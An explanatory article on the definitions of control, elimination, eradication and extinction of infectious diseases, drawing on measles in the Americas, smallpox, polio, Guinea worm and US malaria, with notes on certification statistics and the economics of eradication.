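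A country loses its measles elimination status if one strain of the virus circulates there without a break for 12 months or more. Viruses count as the same strain if they share both a genotype, which is a broad genetic family of measles viruses, and a lineage within it. A country can therefore have a new imported outbreak every month and keep its status, regardless of the number of cases, as long as each chain of transmission ends before 12 months.

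The arithmetic of R gives some support for the 12-month limit. Measles takes roughly two weeks to pass from one person to the next, so a year contains about 26 generations. With an R of 0.9, an imported case leads on average to 0.9²⁶, or about 0.06, cases in the 26th generation, so the chance that the chain survives that long is at most 6 or 7 in 100. With an R of 0.72, the highest of the American estimates, the chance is at most about 1 in 5,000. A chain that lasts a year is therefore good evidence that R has been close to 1 or above it, at least in the communities where the virus is spreading.

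Proving that a chain of transmission is unbroken can be difficult when neighbouring countries have the same virus. PAHO's *Fifth Annual Meeting*, the commission's report on 2025, found that one lineage of genotype D8 predominated in that year's outbreaks. If the virus dies out in one country and a traveller brings the same lineage back from a neighbouring country, the laboratory result may look like continuous local spread. Investigators then have to trace who infected whom, and may sequence the complete genome to find smaller differences.

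PAHO's rule follows De Serres and colleagues in disregarding short chains from imported cases. However, they consider whether sustained transmission can occur, while PAHO withdraws the status only once it has occurred. A country can therefore lose much of its immunity and keep its status until a chain has lasted a year. Years before the United States lost its status, the study of 2001–2014 had found signs that measles was spreading more easily there.

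### Losing and regaining the status, 2016 to 2026

In 1994, the countries of the Americas adopted the goal of eliminating measles. An expert panel judged in 2000 that measles was no longer endemic in the United States. The region's last endemic case before verification was in Venezuela in 2002, and in 2016 the Americas became the first WHO region verified as having eliminated measles.

Venezuela lost its measles elimination status in 2018, after an outbreak that began in 2017, and regained it in 2023, after about four years without endemic transmission. Brazil lost its status in 2019, had its last endemic case in June 2022 and regained the status in November 2024. With both countries verified again, the Americas also regained their status as a region in 2024.

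By then another measles outbreak had already begun. It started in the Canadian province of New Brunswick in October 2024 and spread to much of the country. A year later it was still going, with more than 5,000 confirmed cases. On 10 November 2025, PAHO announced that endemic transmission had returned to Canada (*PAHO calls for regional action as the Americas lose measles elimination status*, 2025). The whole region lost its verified elimination status as a result, although every other country kept its own.

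Low vaccination coverage made such outbreaks possible. PAHO reported that in 2024 an average of 79% of people due a second dose of vaccine in the region had received it, against the 95% needed to prevent outbreaks. One person with measles can infect up to 18 others when no one is immune. At that upper figure, each case would lead to an average of 0.9 new cases (18 × 0.05) if 95% of people were protected, and about 3.8 if only 79% were. For the region as a whole, 3.8 is too high, since many people without a second dose have some immunity from the first dose or an earlier infection. But coverage in some communities is far below the regional average. Of the people who caught measles in 2025, 89% were unvaccinated or had no known vaccination record.

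Outbreaks had also begun in the United States in January 2025 and in Mexico the following month. PAHO announced in January 2026 that the commission would review both countries, and PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* explains that it chose the meeting date to give their governments time to prepare detailed reports. The commission reached its conclusion at its annual meeting on 10–13 November. A country's elimination status can therefore be many months out of date, although the delay doesn't change the dates the commission uses to judge whether a chain of transmission has lasted a year.

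On 17 November 2026, PAHO announced that Bolivia, Mexico and the United States had lost their measles elimination status (*PAHO urges countries to step up efforts to stop measles outbreaks*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026), the commission found that the same genotype and lineage had circulated in each country without interruption for at least 12 months. PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, accepted the commission's recommendation to withdraw the status and said that elimination "is not a trophy that is won once" (Inquisitr, *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status*, 2026).

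The case counts show that elimination status depends little on the size of an outbreak. The 2025 figures come from an alert that PAHO issued in February 2026, and the 2026 figures, which run to mid-July, come from a risk assessment it published in August.

| Country | Cases in 2025 | Cases in 2026, to mid-July | Elimination status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 1 | 28,543 | Kept |
| Mexico | 6,428 | 12,120 | Lost in November 2026 |
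| United States | 2,242 | 2,260 | Lost in November 2026 |
| Canada | 5,436 | 1,102 | Lost in November 2025 |
| Bolivia | 597 | 82 | Lost in November 2026 |

Guatemala had 28,543 cases, by far the most, but kept its elimination status because its outbreak had not yet lasted a year. Bolivia had only 82 cases in more than six months and lost its status. In April, PAHO described transmission in Bolivia as low and concentrated in Santa Cruz, but a nationwide vaccination campaign that began in March was making slow progress. A parent deciding whether a child is in danger this month would learn much more from Guatemala's case count than from its elimination status. A health ministry can use the status to judge whether the country can still end a chain of infection.

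The outbreaks kept growing after July. 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) reports 58,213 confirmed cases and 82 deaths in the region by 13 November, compared with 466 cases in all of 2024. Inquisitr reports 5,412 cases in the United States in 2026, more than twice the mid-July count. The virus was spreading there mainly among unvaccinated people, at the highest rate in over 30 years, according to PBS News' *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status* (2026).

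Losing the status carries no formal penalty. To regain it, a country has to submit a plan for correcting its failures, go at least 12 months without endemic transmission and pass the same review as before. Barbosa said on 17 November that Canada had interrupted the chain of transmission that led to the loss of its status. For the region to recover its verification, the United States, Mexico and Bolivia will have to do the same, and Guatemala may soon have to as well. If Guatemala's outbreak is a single unbroken chain, it will have lasted 12 months around the turn of the year.

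## Eradication: zero infections worldwide, for good

Dowdle defines eradication as a permanent, worldwide reduction of new infections to zero, after which control measures are no longer needed. A country that has eliminated measles within its borders still pays for vaccination every year because infected travellers keep arriving, but it could stop if the disease were eradicated.

Winter and Moss (2024), in *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication*, compare the Dahlem definition of eradication with that of the 1993 task force. The task force required zero cases of a disease, while the Dahlem participants required zero infections and added the word "permanent". The yaws campaign had already shown that the numbers of cases and infections can differ widely.

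### Smallpox and rinderpest

Smallpox is the only human disease that meets all four conditions. The last natural case of the severe form was in Bangladesh in October 1975. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali town of Merca, fell ill with the milder form on 26 October 1977, and nobody has caught smallpox naturally since. An international commission certified eradication on 9 December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it on 8 May 1980.

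New smallpox infections rose above zero once in between, in 1978, when virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected two people. Apart from that outbreak, the count was easy to trust. Almost everyone who caught smallpox developed an obvious rash, and no animal carried the virus, so health workers who found all the patients had found nearly all the infections.

Smallpox also left no lifelong carriers, which helps meet the requirement that eradication be permanent. Nobody can observe that an infection has gone for good. A commission can only look for sources from which it could return, whether a person, an animal or an undetected chain of transmission, and find none.

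By the mid-1980s every country had ended routine smallpox vaccination, and governments no longer asked travellers for vaccination certificates. Some countries kept emergency stocks of vaccine, and a few still vaccinate certain soldiers and laboratory workers, because stocks of the virus survive and scientists could rebuild it. Ending routine vaccination also left more people vulnerable to mpox, a related virus that animals carry, because the smallpox vaccine protects against it. Few people had expected this to matter much, but mpox has become more common as fewer people have had the vaccine.

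Rinderpest, or cattle plague, is the only other disease people have eradicated. It was a viral infection of cattle and buffalo, related to measles, and could kill most of a herd. The last known outbreak was among wild buffalo in Kenya in 2001. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization ended its field operations against rinderpest in October 2010 and declared the disease eradicated in June 2011. Rinderpest counts because the Dahlem definition isn't limited to human infections.

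Countries had to stop vaccinating cattle against rinderpest before they could show that the disease was gone, because the usual blood test could not distinguish antibodies produced by the vaccine from those produced by infection. After stopping, they waited and tested animals born afterwards. By the time rinderpest was declared eradicated, they had already shown that they could manage without vaccination, their main measure against it.

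### Polio: which pathogen has gone?

Wild poliovirus, meaning the virus that circulated before there was a vaccine, has three types, and immunity to one gives little protection against the others. Wild type 2 was last detected in 1999, and WHO announced its eradication in 2015. Wild type 3 was last detected in 2012, and WHO announced its eradication in 2019. Wild type 1 still spreads in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

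Yet type 2 poliovirus still paralyses children, because the oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus that multiplies in a child's gut and can spread to others. The virus soon dies out in a well-vaccinated town, but where many children are unprotected it can spread for months, accumulating mutations until it can paralyse again. Specialists call the mutated virus circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus.

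In 2016, after wild type 2 poliovirus had been eradicated, countries removed the type 2 component from the routine oral vaccine. Fewer children then had gut immunity to type 2, and outbreaks of the vaccine-derived virus increased. An injected vaccine made from killed virus cannot cause such outbreaks and protects children from paralysis, but it does much less to stop them passing the virus on. Health workers therefore still use oral type 2 vaccine to end outbreaks, although each use can start another. A newer version of the oral vaccine mutates less readily.

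The Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, the independent body that will decide whether polio has gone, reported 448 cases of paralysis from vaccine-derived type 2 virus in 2024, against 99 from wild type 1 (*Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission*, 2026). The vaccine-derived type 2 count for 2025 was 161 by mid-November, a large improvement. But the commission concluded that vaccine-derived viruses had in effect replaced wild ones in Africa, and it called the resulting paralysis "unacceptable".

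Whether type 2 counts as eradicated depends on what the "specific" pathogen in Dowdle's definition is. If it is all type 2 poliovirus, then type 2 is not eradicated, because people are still catching it. If it is only wild type 2, there have been no new infections worldwide for over 25 years and there is no sign that they will return, which satisfies three of the four conditions.

The fourth condition, that control measures are no longer needed, is harder. Children still need protection from type 2 paralysis, and laboratories still have to look for the virus, although countries arguably did stop a measure against wild type 2 when they changed the vaccine in 2016. The wild strain and its vaccine-derived relatives cause the same illness and require the same vaccines, so no health ministry can stop protecting people against one while the other circulates. WHO's 2015 announcement is accurate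 about a strain of virus, but by the full 1997 definition, neither wild type 2 nor type 2 as a whole has been eradicated.

Before countries stop using the oral polio vaccine altogether, the certification commission wants separate certifications that wild type 1 is eradicated and that circulating vaccine-derived type 2 is eliminated, as well as two years without persistent outbreaks of vaccine-derived types 1 and 3. If everything goes to schedule, its use could end in 2031, after large final vaccination campaigns in 46 countries.

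Permanent eradication is also harder because people with certain immune disorders can excrete vaccine-derived poliovirus for years. In January 2025 a child in Algeria was paralysed by type 1 virus that investigators linked to such a patient. It was the first documented case of virus from such a patient starting to circulate in a community. The only antiviral drug available for these patients is still experimental, and doctors can give it only on compassionate grounds.

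Wild poliovirus type 1 is not close to eradication either. In November 2025 the commission judged it "highly unlikely" that transmission would end by the close of 2026, and said that even if it did, eradication could not be certified before 2029. WHO has treated the international spread of polio as an emergency since May 2014. It extended its emergency recommendations again after a committee meeting in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*.

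Events since then have supported the commission's pessimism. Afghanistan had reported nine wild cases by late October 2025. A year later it had 42, according to *Afghanistan reports 6 wild poliovius cases in past week* (Herriman, 2026). Afghan vaccinators have been unable to go from house to house since October 2024, so parents must take their children to a vaccination site, and the youngest children often go unvaccinated. The news is better from Africa, where vaccine-derived virus is the main problem. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports 183 cases there in 2026, as of September.

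### Guinea worm: does an infected dog count?

Guinea worm has no vaccine and no drug treatment. People swallow the larvae in drinking water, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges through a blister, usually on the leg or foot. Many patients put the limb in water to ease the burning, and the worm then releases new larvae. Campaigners have relied on water filters, larvicide, health education and keeping patients out of ponds. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports that human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to ten in 2025.

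Far more animals than people now have Guinea worm. The Carter Center (2026) reports 694 infections in total for 2025, as the table shows.

| Country | Human cases | Infected animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 0 | 445 |
| Chad | 4 | 147 |
| Angola | 0 | 70 |
| Mali | 0 | 17 |
| South Sudan | 2 | 4 |
| Ethiopia | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **684** |

The definition of eradication covers infection with a pathogen in any host, so guinea worm infections in animals count too. If only human infections counted, Cameroon would already look free of the disease. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) reports that worms from people, dogs and cats around the border between Cameroon and Chad belong to one genetic population. An infected dog that wades into a pond can therefore infect the next person who drinks from it, so a count of zero in people would not last. Before WHO declares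 eradication, every country must be free of both human and animal infections.

Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues note in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* that transmission among dogs has complicated the campaign since 2012. Winter and Moss list the absence of any animal reservoir first among the Dahlem preconditions for eradication, a condition guinea worm would no longer meet. But Dowdle writes that a separate reservoir is not an absolute barrier if people can target it effectively, and much of the work against guinea worm now consists of tying up dogs and burying fish guts before dogs can eat them.

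It seems to work when villages do enough of it. Cameroon found 88 infected animals in the first four months of 2026, down from 250 in the same months of 2025. Ethiopia had the world's only human case up to the end of May. Chad had reduced its animal infections for six years running, but in November Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reported a resurgence in one southern province.

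Cameroon also shows that a country can be free of a disease for years and then lose that status. It eliminated guinea worm in 1997 and WHO certified it free in 2007, but the worm arrived again from Chad about six years ago (The Carter Center, 2025). In April 2026 WHO declared Cameroon endemic once more. In *Dracunculiasis eradication* (2026), its review of 2025, WHO concedes that the target "still feels some distance away".

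### How to show that an infection has gone

Certifiers combine a waiting period with an active search. How long they should wait depends on how long an infection can go unseen. For smallpox, WHO required two years without a case in each formerly affected country, many times longer than a chain of infections could plausibly stay hidden. For Guinea worm, the wait is at least three years, because a worm takes about a year to emerge, so a year without cases mainly shows that few people swallowed larvae the year before.

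Polio can spread unnoticed for much longer. Roughly one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the chance that 600 infections paralyse nobody is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. At ten infections a week, it would take more than a year to reach 600. By late October 2025, doctors in Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, had found no wild polio cases that year, but laboratories kept finding the virus in sewage.

In an active search, health workers look for cases instead of waiting for patients to turn up. Guinea worm programmes pay cash rewards for reports. In 2025 they investigated more than a million rumours, nearly all within 24 hours, and found ten infected people and 684 infected animals. Polio programmes test every child who develops sudden limp paralysis, whatever the likely cause. Other illnesses cause this symptom at a fairly steady rate, so a district that reports no cases of it probably has poor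 surveillance and may have undetected polio.

The certification commission plans to ask regions already free of wild polio to show that they would have detected it if it had circulated. Africa has unusual evidence of this, because its laboratories keep finding vaccine-derived viruses and would presumably find wild ones too. The same laboratories found 204 "orphan" viruses between 2022 and November 2025. An orphan has no close known relative, which suggests that surveillance missed earlier infections in its chain.

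A random survey can put a number on what a search may have missed. Suppose a share *p* of a population is infected and investigators test *n* members of it at random. Each has a chance of 1 − *p* of being uninfected, so the chance that all *n* tests come back clear is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clear result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

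Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* random samples contain no infection, statisticians can be 95% confident that the infected share is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

Suppose vets want to show that a country with 5 million cattle is free of a disease. They test 3,000 animals at random and find no infections. The 95% upper bound on the share infected is about 3/3,000, or one animal in 1,000, so as many as 5,000 infected cattle could remain. If the test detects only 80% of infections, the bound rises to one in 800, or 6,250 cattle. If only one animal were infected, they would have to test 95% of the cattle to have a 95% chance of finding it, even with a perfect test.

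Sampling alone therefore cannot establish zero, but a contagious disease seldom stays at one animal in 1,000. Once vaccination has stopped and the herd is filling with unprotected calves, each case may infect two more. At that rate, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth generation of infections. If vets repeat the survey after a year or two and still find nothing, it is hard to believe that the infection was there the first time.

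The rule also assumes that the samples are random, but infection often persists in the places investigators cannot reach. Fighting has kept vaccinators out of northern Yemen and delayed shipments of samples from there. A border closure in October 2025 stopped Afghanistan from sending its samples to the laboratory in Pakistan that tests them. Thousands of clear results from accessible districts would be weak evidence that either place is free of infection.

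### Why most of the savings come at the end

Suppose that each year the world spends $100 million on vaccinating against a disease that causes 1,000 cases. Reducing the cases to 500, or to ten, spares people illness and saves the cost of treating them, but vaccination still costs $100 million. Once there are no cases left anywhere, the world can stop vaccinating and save that money too.

The American economist Scott Barrett and Michael Hoel modelled the choice between vaccination rates in *Optimal disease eradication* (2007). They found that, where eradication is possible, the best policy is either a low rate of vaccination or eradication. A high rate that continues forever is never best, because it incurs most of the cost of eradication every year without ever bringing the savings that eradication would.

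Smallpox is the best example. The campaign of 1967–1979 cost about $300 million, about a third of it from international donors. The official history, *Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), estimates that the world has since saved more than $1 billion a year on vaccination, treatment and border checks. At that rate, the campaign recovered its cost in under four months. Countries that were already free of smallpox saved money too. The United States had its last outbreak in 1949 but, by one estimate, was still spending about $150 million a year on protection in the late 1960s.

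But the savings depend on every country succeeding. In *Eradication versus control* (2004) and related papers, Barrett treats eradication as a problem of international cooperation, in which the least successful country determines the result for all. Suppose 100 countries can each end transmission at home for $10 million, and each will save $50 million if all of them succeed. If only 99 succeed, they have spent $990 million and must all continue to vaccinate.

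Each government's best choice then depends on what it expects the others to do. If it is confident that they will finish, it can expect to gain $40 million by finishing too. If it thinks one will fail, it may prefer to save its $10 million. Some governments may not want to finish even if the others do, because they have deadlier diseases to deal with. The other 99 countries would together save nearly $5 billion if the last one finished, so they should be willing to pay its bill even at a hundred times the usual amount, though each would prefer that the others pay.

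Wild polio can spread far from a country that fails to stop it. Virus from Pakistan caused an outbreak in southern Africa that was declared over only in 2024, and Germany detected imported wild poliovirus in 2025. The polio initiative considers ending transmission in Afghanistan and Pakistan the cheapest way for every other country to protect itself from wild poliovirus type 1.

### The cost of the last cases, and of failure

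But the last cases cost the most to prevent, as they did in the malaria campaign. The polio initiative started in 1988 as a temporary effort that aimed to finish by 2000, yet its budget target for 2026 is about $780 million, within a five-year plan for $6.9 billion. Dividing its annual budget by the few dozen wild polio cases each year would exaggerate the cost per case, because most of the money prevents cases that would otherwise occur.

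Delay can cancel the financial gain. Suppose a hypothetical campaign costs $800 million a year more than control would, and saves $1 billion a year forever once it succeeds. Economists usually discount future money by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. The table shows the value today, in billions of dollars, of the campaign's total costs and savings.

| Length of campaign | Yearly discount | Costs | Savings |
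|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3% | 3.7 | 28.8 |
| 30 years | 3% | 15.7 | 13.7 |
| 30 years | 1% | 20.6 | 74.2 |

A five-year campaign would be worth trying on financial grounds alone even with only about a one-in-seven chance of success. At the same discount rate, a 30-year campaign loses money even if success is certain, but at a rate of 1% it is an excellent investment. Dowdle reports that the Dahlem participants were unsure whether to discount the distant benefits of eradication at all, and preferred to compare programmes by their effects on health. The table leaves out those effects, which may well justify a campaign that loses money.

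Eradicating polio will also save less than the smallpox example suggests. After countries stop using the oral vaccine, they will still need the injected one, which costs more to buy and deliver, for years in case vaccine-derived virus reappears. Eradication saves the most when the measures can stop completely, as they nearly did for smallpox.

Dowdle warns that a failed eradication campaign damages the credibility of public health and the confidence of health workers, and that even a successful one can divert staff and money from more important diseases. He also lists benefits that can outlast a campaign, such as trained staff and better surveillance. These benefits are real, but a government could pay for them without promising to eradicate anything.

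For measles, a 2021 WHO assessment quoted by Winter and Moss advised setting a date for eradication only once the end was in sight, and then moving "big and fast" to avoid a "premature and drawn-out" effort. Measles is far from that point. In 2022, only 65 of 194 countries gave a first dose of vaccine to at least 95% of children. Winter and Moss also describe a study of 93 countries in which, even under the best vaccination scenarios, at most 36 had a better than 75% chance of eliminating measles by 2050.

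## Whether a disease can be eradicated from one region

Dowdle defines eradication as zero new infections worldwide, so by that definition no single country can eradicate a disease. Many specialists had used the word differently. The United States began a National Malaria Eradication Program in 1947, and WHO certified in 1970 that the country had eradicated malaria, according to CDC's *The History of Malaria in the United States* (2024). Malaria was still common in much of Africa and Asia then. Decades before the Dahlem Workshop, specialists were already arguing about whether "eradication" could apply to a single region, and the workshop did not end the argument.

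### The dispute before 1997

Aidan Cockburn, an anthropologist who studied infectious diseases, took the strictest view, writing in 1961 that eradication had failed as long as one member of the pathogen's species survived. The American Society for Microbiology's *Disease Eradication* points out that even smallpox is not eradicated by that standard. Cockburn thought that eradication in one region was unstable, because a carrier or an insect could bring the infection back at any time. He argued that if a country had to keep up its measures to prevent this, its programme was one of control.

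Fred Soper, who had led the fight against yellow fever in Brazil, was more permissive. In 1962 he defined eradication as removing any possibility that a disease will occur, even if all preventive measures stop. He accepted that a country or region could achieve this too, with the proviso "unless reintroduction occurs". A year later J. M. Andrews and A. D. Langmuir required only a continued absence of transmission within a specified area.

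Soper's *Rehabilitation of the Eradication Concept in Prevention of Communicable Diseases* (1965) draws on his own experience to describe how hard it was to keep *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever in cities, out of cleared areas. By 1933 it had vanished from many towns on Brazil's north-eastern coast, but it kept returning, first from the suburbs and then from the countryside. Each time, clearing the next ring of land cost less than guarding the edge of the last one. By 1946 the mosquitoes were arriving from neighbouring countries. Brazil proposed clearing Paraguay, but the Rockefeller Foundation, which had paid for much of the earlier work, replied that Brazil would then have to defend Paraguay's border with Argentina instead. In 1947 the governments of the Americas agreed to clear the whole hemisphere.

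Soper's lecture notes, *Administration Is Essence of Eradication* (1965), reduce the problem to a choice of "defensible limits or continuing expansion". The hemisphere turned out not to be a defensible limit either. Miller, Barrett and Henderson write in *Control and Eradication* (2006) that Soper reported near-complete success outside the United States by 1961, but that the mosquito had re-established itself in Central and South America by the 1980s. On this evidence, Cockburn was right that regional eradication is unstable. Soper didn't really deny this, as he wrote that national successes would need "eternal vigilance".

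Anthony Payne, an epidemiologist at Yale, preferred a separate name for the lesser achievement. "Eradicate" comes from the Latin for root and "eliminate" from the Latin for threshold, so he suggested that a disease is eliminated once it is beyond some threshold, which could be a low level of disease or the border of a territory. WHO still uses the first meaning when it speaks of eliminating leprosy as a public health problem, and the 1997 definitions use the second.

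In *Can Tuberculosis Be Eradicated?* (1963), James Perkins, who ran the National Tuberculosis Association in the United States, illustrated Payne's point with a cat. Someone who throws a cat out of the door has eliminated it from the house, but the cat is still alive and may crawl back in. Perkins still thought the distinction had little practical use, because anyone who speaks of elimination has to say from where, and could just as well speak of eradication and name the place.

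Others wanted the word "eradication" to apply only to the whole world. Perkins reports that a committee of the American Public Health Association unanimously agreed on this in October 1962. E. Harold Hinman (1966), in *How Much Control of Communicable Diseases?*, took the same position and added that national programmes made sense only as part of a global effort.

According to Cohen and colleagues, the first official document to distinguish elimination from eradication was the report of an international conference, published in 1982. It defined elimination as the disappearance of transmission from an area of any size. Imported cases could reverse elimination, but even temporary success was valuable as evidence that worldwide eradication was feasible.

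The virologist Frank Fenner became stricter about applying the word "eradication" to a single region. He was the lead author of the official history of smallpox eradication, which reported in 1988 that most epidemiologists would accept the term for an area large and isolated enough to make reinfection unlikely. Ten years later, in a Dahlem book chapter written with Dowdle and another colleague, he called "regional eradication" an oxymoron, because the risk of importation never goes away.

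Fenner's objection is stronger for measles than for malaria, which spreads only where the mosquitoes and climate suit it. Cohen and colleagues point out that 24 countries that "eradicated" malaria during the global campaign were still free of it decades later. Most of them were islands or bordered another country that had succeeded.

### Atlanta in 1998 and Frankfurt in 2010

The Dahlem definitions met resistance within a year. At the 1998 conference in Atlanta, one participant complained that dictionaries gave "elimination" and "eradication" the same meaning and said that "a number of us would like to eradicate the word 'elimination'". CDC's *Comments and Discussion Following Workgroup Reports* also records an objection to both words from someone who worked with people with spina bifida, a condition present from birth. Some people with the condition, and some parents, heard talk of eliminating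 it as a wish to end their own or their children's lives. Another speaker defended "elimination", arguing that controlling, eliminating and eradicating an infection take different strategies.

Eight specialists, including Dowdle, met in Atlanta on 1–2 June to work through the complaints, only 15 months after the Dahlem Workshop. CDC's *Post-Conference Small Group Report* concludes that the field should consider dropping "elimination" altogether, because the distinction between elimination and eradication was hard to convey, many languages use the same word for both, and phrases such as "elimination as a public health problem" had added to the confusion.

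The group proposed three terms instead of five:

- Control would be a reduction of disease in a defined area, with a figure for how large the reduction should be.
- Eradication would be the absence of the pathogen from nature in a defined area, as a result of deliberate efforts. Measures could stop once there was no longer a risk of importation.
- Extinction would keep its Dahlem meaning.

This scheme solves the translation problem, but a finance minister who heard the word "eradication" could no longer assume that spending on measures would end. The minister would first have to ask whether the disease could come back from abroad, and for any region smaller than the world, it usually could.

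The question came up again at a forum in Frankfurt from 29 August to 3 September 2010, chaired by Stephen Cochi of CDC, another member of the Atlanta group. Two of the four working groups had to consider whether the terms needed refining, according to the programme, the Ernst Strüngmann Forum's *Disease Eradication in the Context of Global Health in the 21st Century*. Cochi and Dowdle presented the result in "The Eradication of Infectious Diseases", the opening chapter of the book *Disease Eradication in the 21st Century*. The forum proposed three terms, global eradication, regional eradication and elimination, and left countries to decide, based on the risk, when to stop their measures.

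The Frankfurt proposal brought back the term "regional eradication" and kept "elimination". Under the proposal, applying a label no longer automatically meant ending a programme. Even after global eradication, a government worried about laboratory stocks could reasonably keep some measures in place.

### Four verdicts on malaria in the United States

The American malaria programme began on 1 July 1947 in 13 south-eastern states. Workers drained breeding sites and sprayed the insecticide DDT inside rural homes, more than 4.65 million times by the end of 1949. Reported cases fell from 15,000 in 1947 to 2,000 in 1950. The CDC withdrew from field operations in 1951 and 1952 and turned to surveillance. Infected travellers have continued to arrive and occasionally start outbreaks. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that people had again caught malaria in southern states.

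CDC has changed how it describes this history. A CDC web page last modified in 2004 calls malaria "eradicated by 1949". A version archived in 2012, *Elimination of Malaria in the United States (1947 — 1951)*, uses "elimination" and says that the definition "has evolved a bit". Both pages say that the country was declared free of malaria "as a significant public health problem" in 1949. Because 2,000 cases were reported in 1950, the 1997 definitions would class this as control. The declaration was probably also too early by the test that the National Malaria Society adopted in 1951, which required three years without a primary indigenous case.

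The verdict on the years since the 1950s depends on whose definition is used.

| Definition | Has the United States eradicated malaria? | Was it right to stop spraying? |
|---|---|---|
| Cockburn, 1961 | No. The parasite survives abroad and can return. | The definition doesn't settle this, but if other measures are needed to keep malaria out, the country is still only controlling it. |
| Soper, 1962 | Yes, "unless reintroduction occurs". | Yes. Malaria should stay away without any measures until someone brings it back. |
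| Dahlem, 1997 | No. At most it has eliminated the infection, and by a literal reading only in years without local cases. | Unclear. Measures must continue, but the definition doesn't say which. |
| Atlanta, 1998 | Yes, if parasites inside infected travellers don't count as present "in nature". | No, by a literal reading, because the risk of importation remains. |

Soper's "yes" depends heavily on his proviso. In the late 2000s, about 1,200 cases were imported each year, so the disease was reintroduced about three times a day. The Atlanta definition has the opposite weakness, because its rule for stopping would have kept American workers spraying houses for decades after local transmission had ended.

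The Dahlem and Atlanta definitions also require the decline to result from deliberate efforts, and it isn't certain how much of it did. Becky Little, writing for History.com, reports that the historian Margaret Humphreys doubts how much the national programme contributed. Malaria was declining before the programme started. In the Tennessee Valley, it affected 30% of the population in 1933 and had almost disappeared by 1947. But a federal agency had been managing water levels and applying insecticide there, which means much of that earlier decline was also deliberate.

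### When the choice of word matters

Some of this dispute is only about words. A health officer in Georgia in 1955 had to look for malaria patients, treat them and respond to any outbreak, whether the state had "eliminated" malaria or "regionally eradicated" it. Perkins was right that the two phrases mean the same thing once the speaker names the area, provided that health officers must do the same work afterward in either case.

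However, the definitions differ on when control measures can stop, which matters in practice. A. R. Hinman dealt with this better than most in a 1984 article quoted by Cohen and colleagues. By his definitions, a country has achieved elimination when the disease no longer occurs there continuously but the threat from outside is so great that control efforts must go on. It has achieved regional eradication when surveillance and a prompt response to imported cases are enough, as has been true of malaria in the United States since the 1950s. The 1997 wording puts both kinds of country under "elimination", although only the first has to keep paying for spraying.

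The reproduction number after spraying stops determines which kind a country is. Suppose two countries each import 100 cases of malaria a year, and both stop spraying but continue to find and treat patients. In the first, the reproduction number is then 0.3. The imported cases lead to about 43 local ones a year, by the R/(1 − R) formula, and every chain of infection dies out. In the second, the reproduction number rises to 1.5, so 100 cases lead to 150, those lead to 225, and malaria becomes endemic again. Before they stopped spraying, both countries could have reported the same number of local cases and held the same certificate.

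The global malaria campaign had a fixed procedure for stopping. E. Harold Hinman explains that spraying ended during a "consolidation" phase, in which workers visited every home at least monthly to look for fever. The phase lasted at least three years, because malaria can relapse for about that long. After that, the ordinary health service only had to watch for imported cases. In 1965 Hinman found it "most reassuring" that more than 350 million people in India no longer needed their houses sprayed. According to CDC's history, cases there climbed back to substantial levels after the efforts ceased. The campaign also faced other problems, including resistance to insecticides and drugs, so the procedure may not be the main reason for the resurgence. But three years without transmission under the measures then in force don't show what will happen once those measures end.

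The other practical difference is how much territory a programme has to plan for. A government that believes in regional eradication may budget only for its own territory and expect to finish, while one that accepts Cockburn's argument, or has had an experience like Brazil's with mosquitoes, will want its neighbours in the programme from the start and may pay for some of their work.

### Why the 1997 wording is still the reference point

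In 2006 Miller and colleagues wrote that no broadly accepted definitions existed, and they avoided the word "elimination" where they could. Four years later, Cohen and colleagues found that the field accepts Dowdle's definitions. Both descriptions are fair, because specialists cite Dowdle's 1997 wording as the standard and then adjust it to suit their disease. In a video for 360info, Laila Khawar, who led the review of WHO's goals, defines elimination as zero locally acquired cases in a defined area. Dowdle also requires zero cases in a defined area, but Khawar makes explicit that imported cases don't count.

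The wording has probably lasted because it uses two separate words to mark the most important practical difference, whether measures can end. Neither replacement makes that difference as easy to remember. Programmes such as the one against measles in the Americas were also already using "elimination". Renaming their goal "regional eradication" would have suggested to funders that the work could finish, even though vaccination had to continue.

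The Atlanta group's complaint about translation still applies. In a language with one word for both elimination and eradication, a health ministry has to name the area, as Perkins recommended in 1962, and say separately which measures must continue.

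## Extinction: no pathogen left in nature or in any laboratory

Eradication ends new infections, while extinction also removes the pathogen from nature and from every laboratory. Smallpox has been eradicated, but variola, the virus that causes it, is not extinct, because one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still keep it. In 1997 people had eradicated no other disease, so Dowdle had no example of extinction to give.

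The Dahlem participants could have expected an extinction soon. In May 1996, ten months before they met, the World Health Assembly had set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying the last known variola stocks. The destruction required the Assembly's final confirmation, which it never gave.

### From about 75 laboratories to two

In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories told WHO they held variola virus. WHO asked them to destroy it or send it to one of a few approved centres, and most had done so by the time the virus escaped in Birmingham, England.

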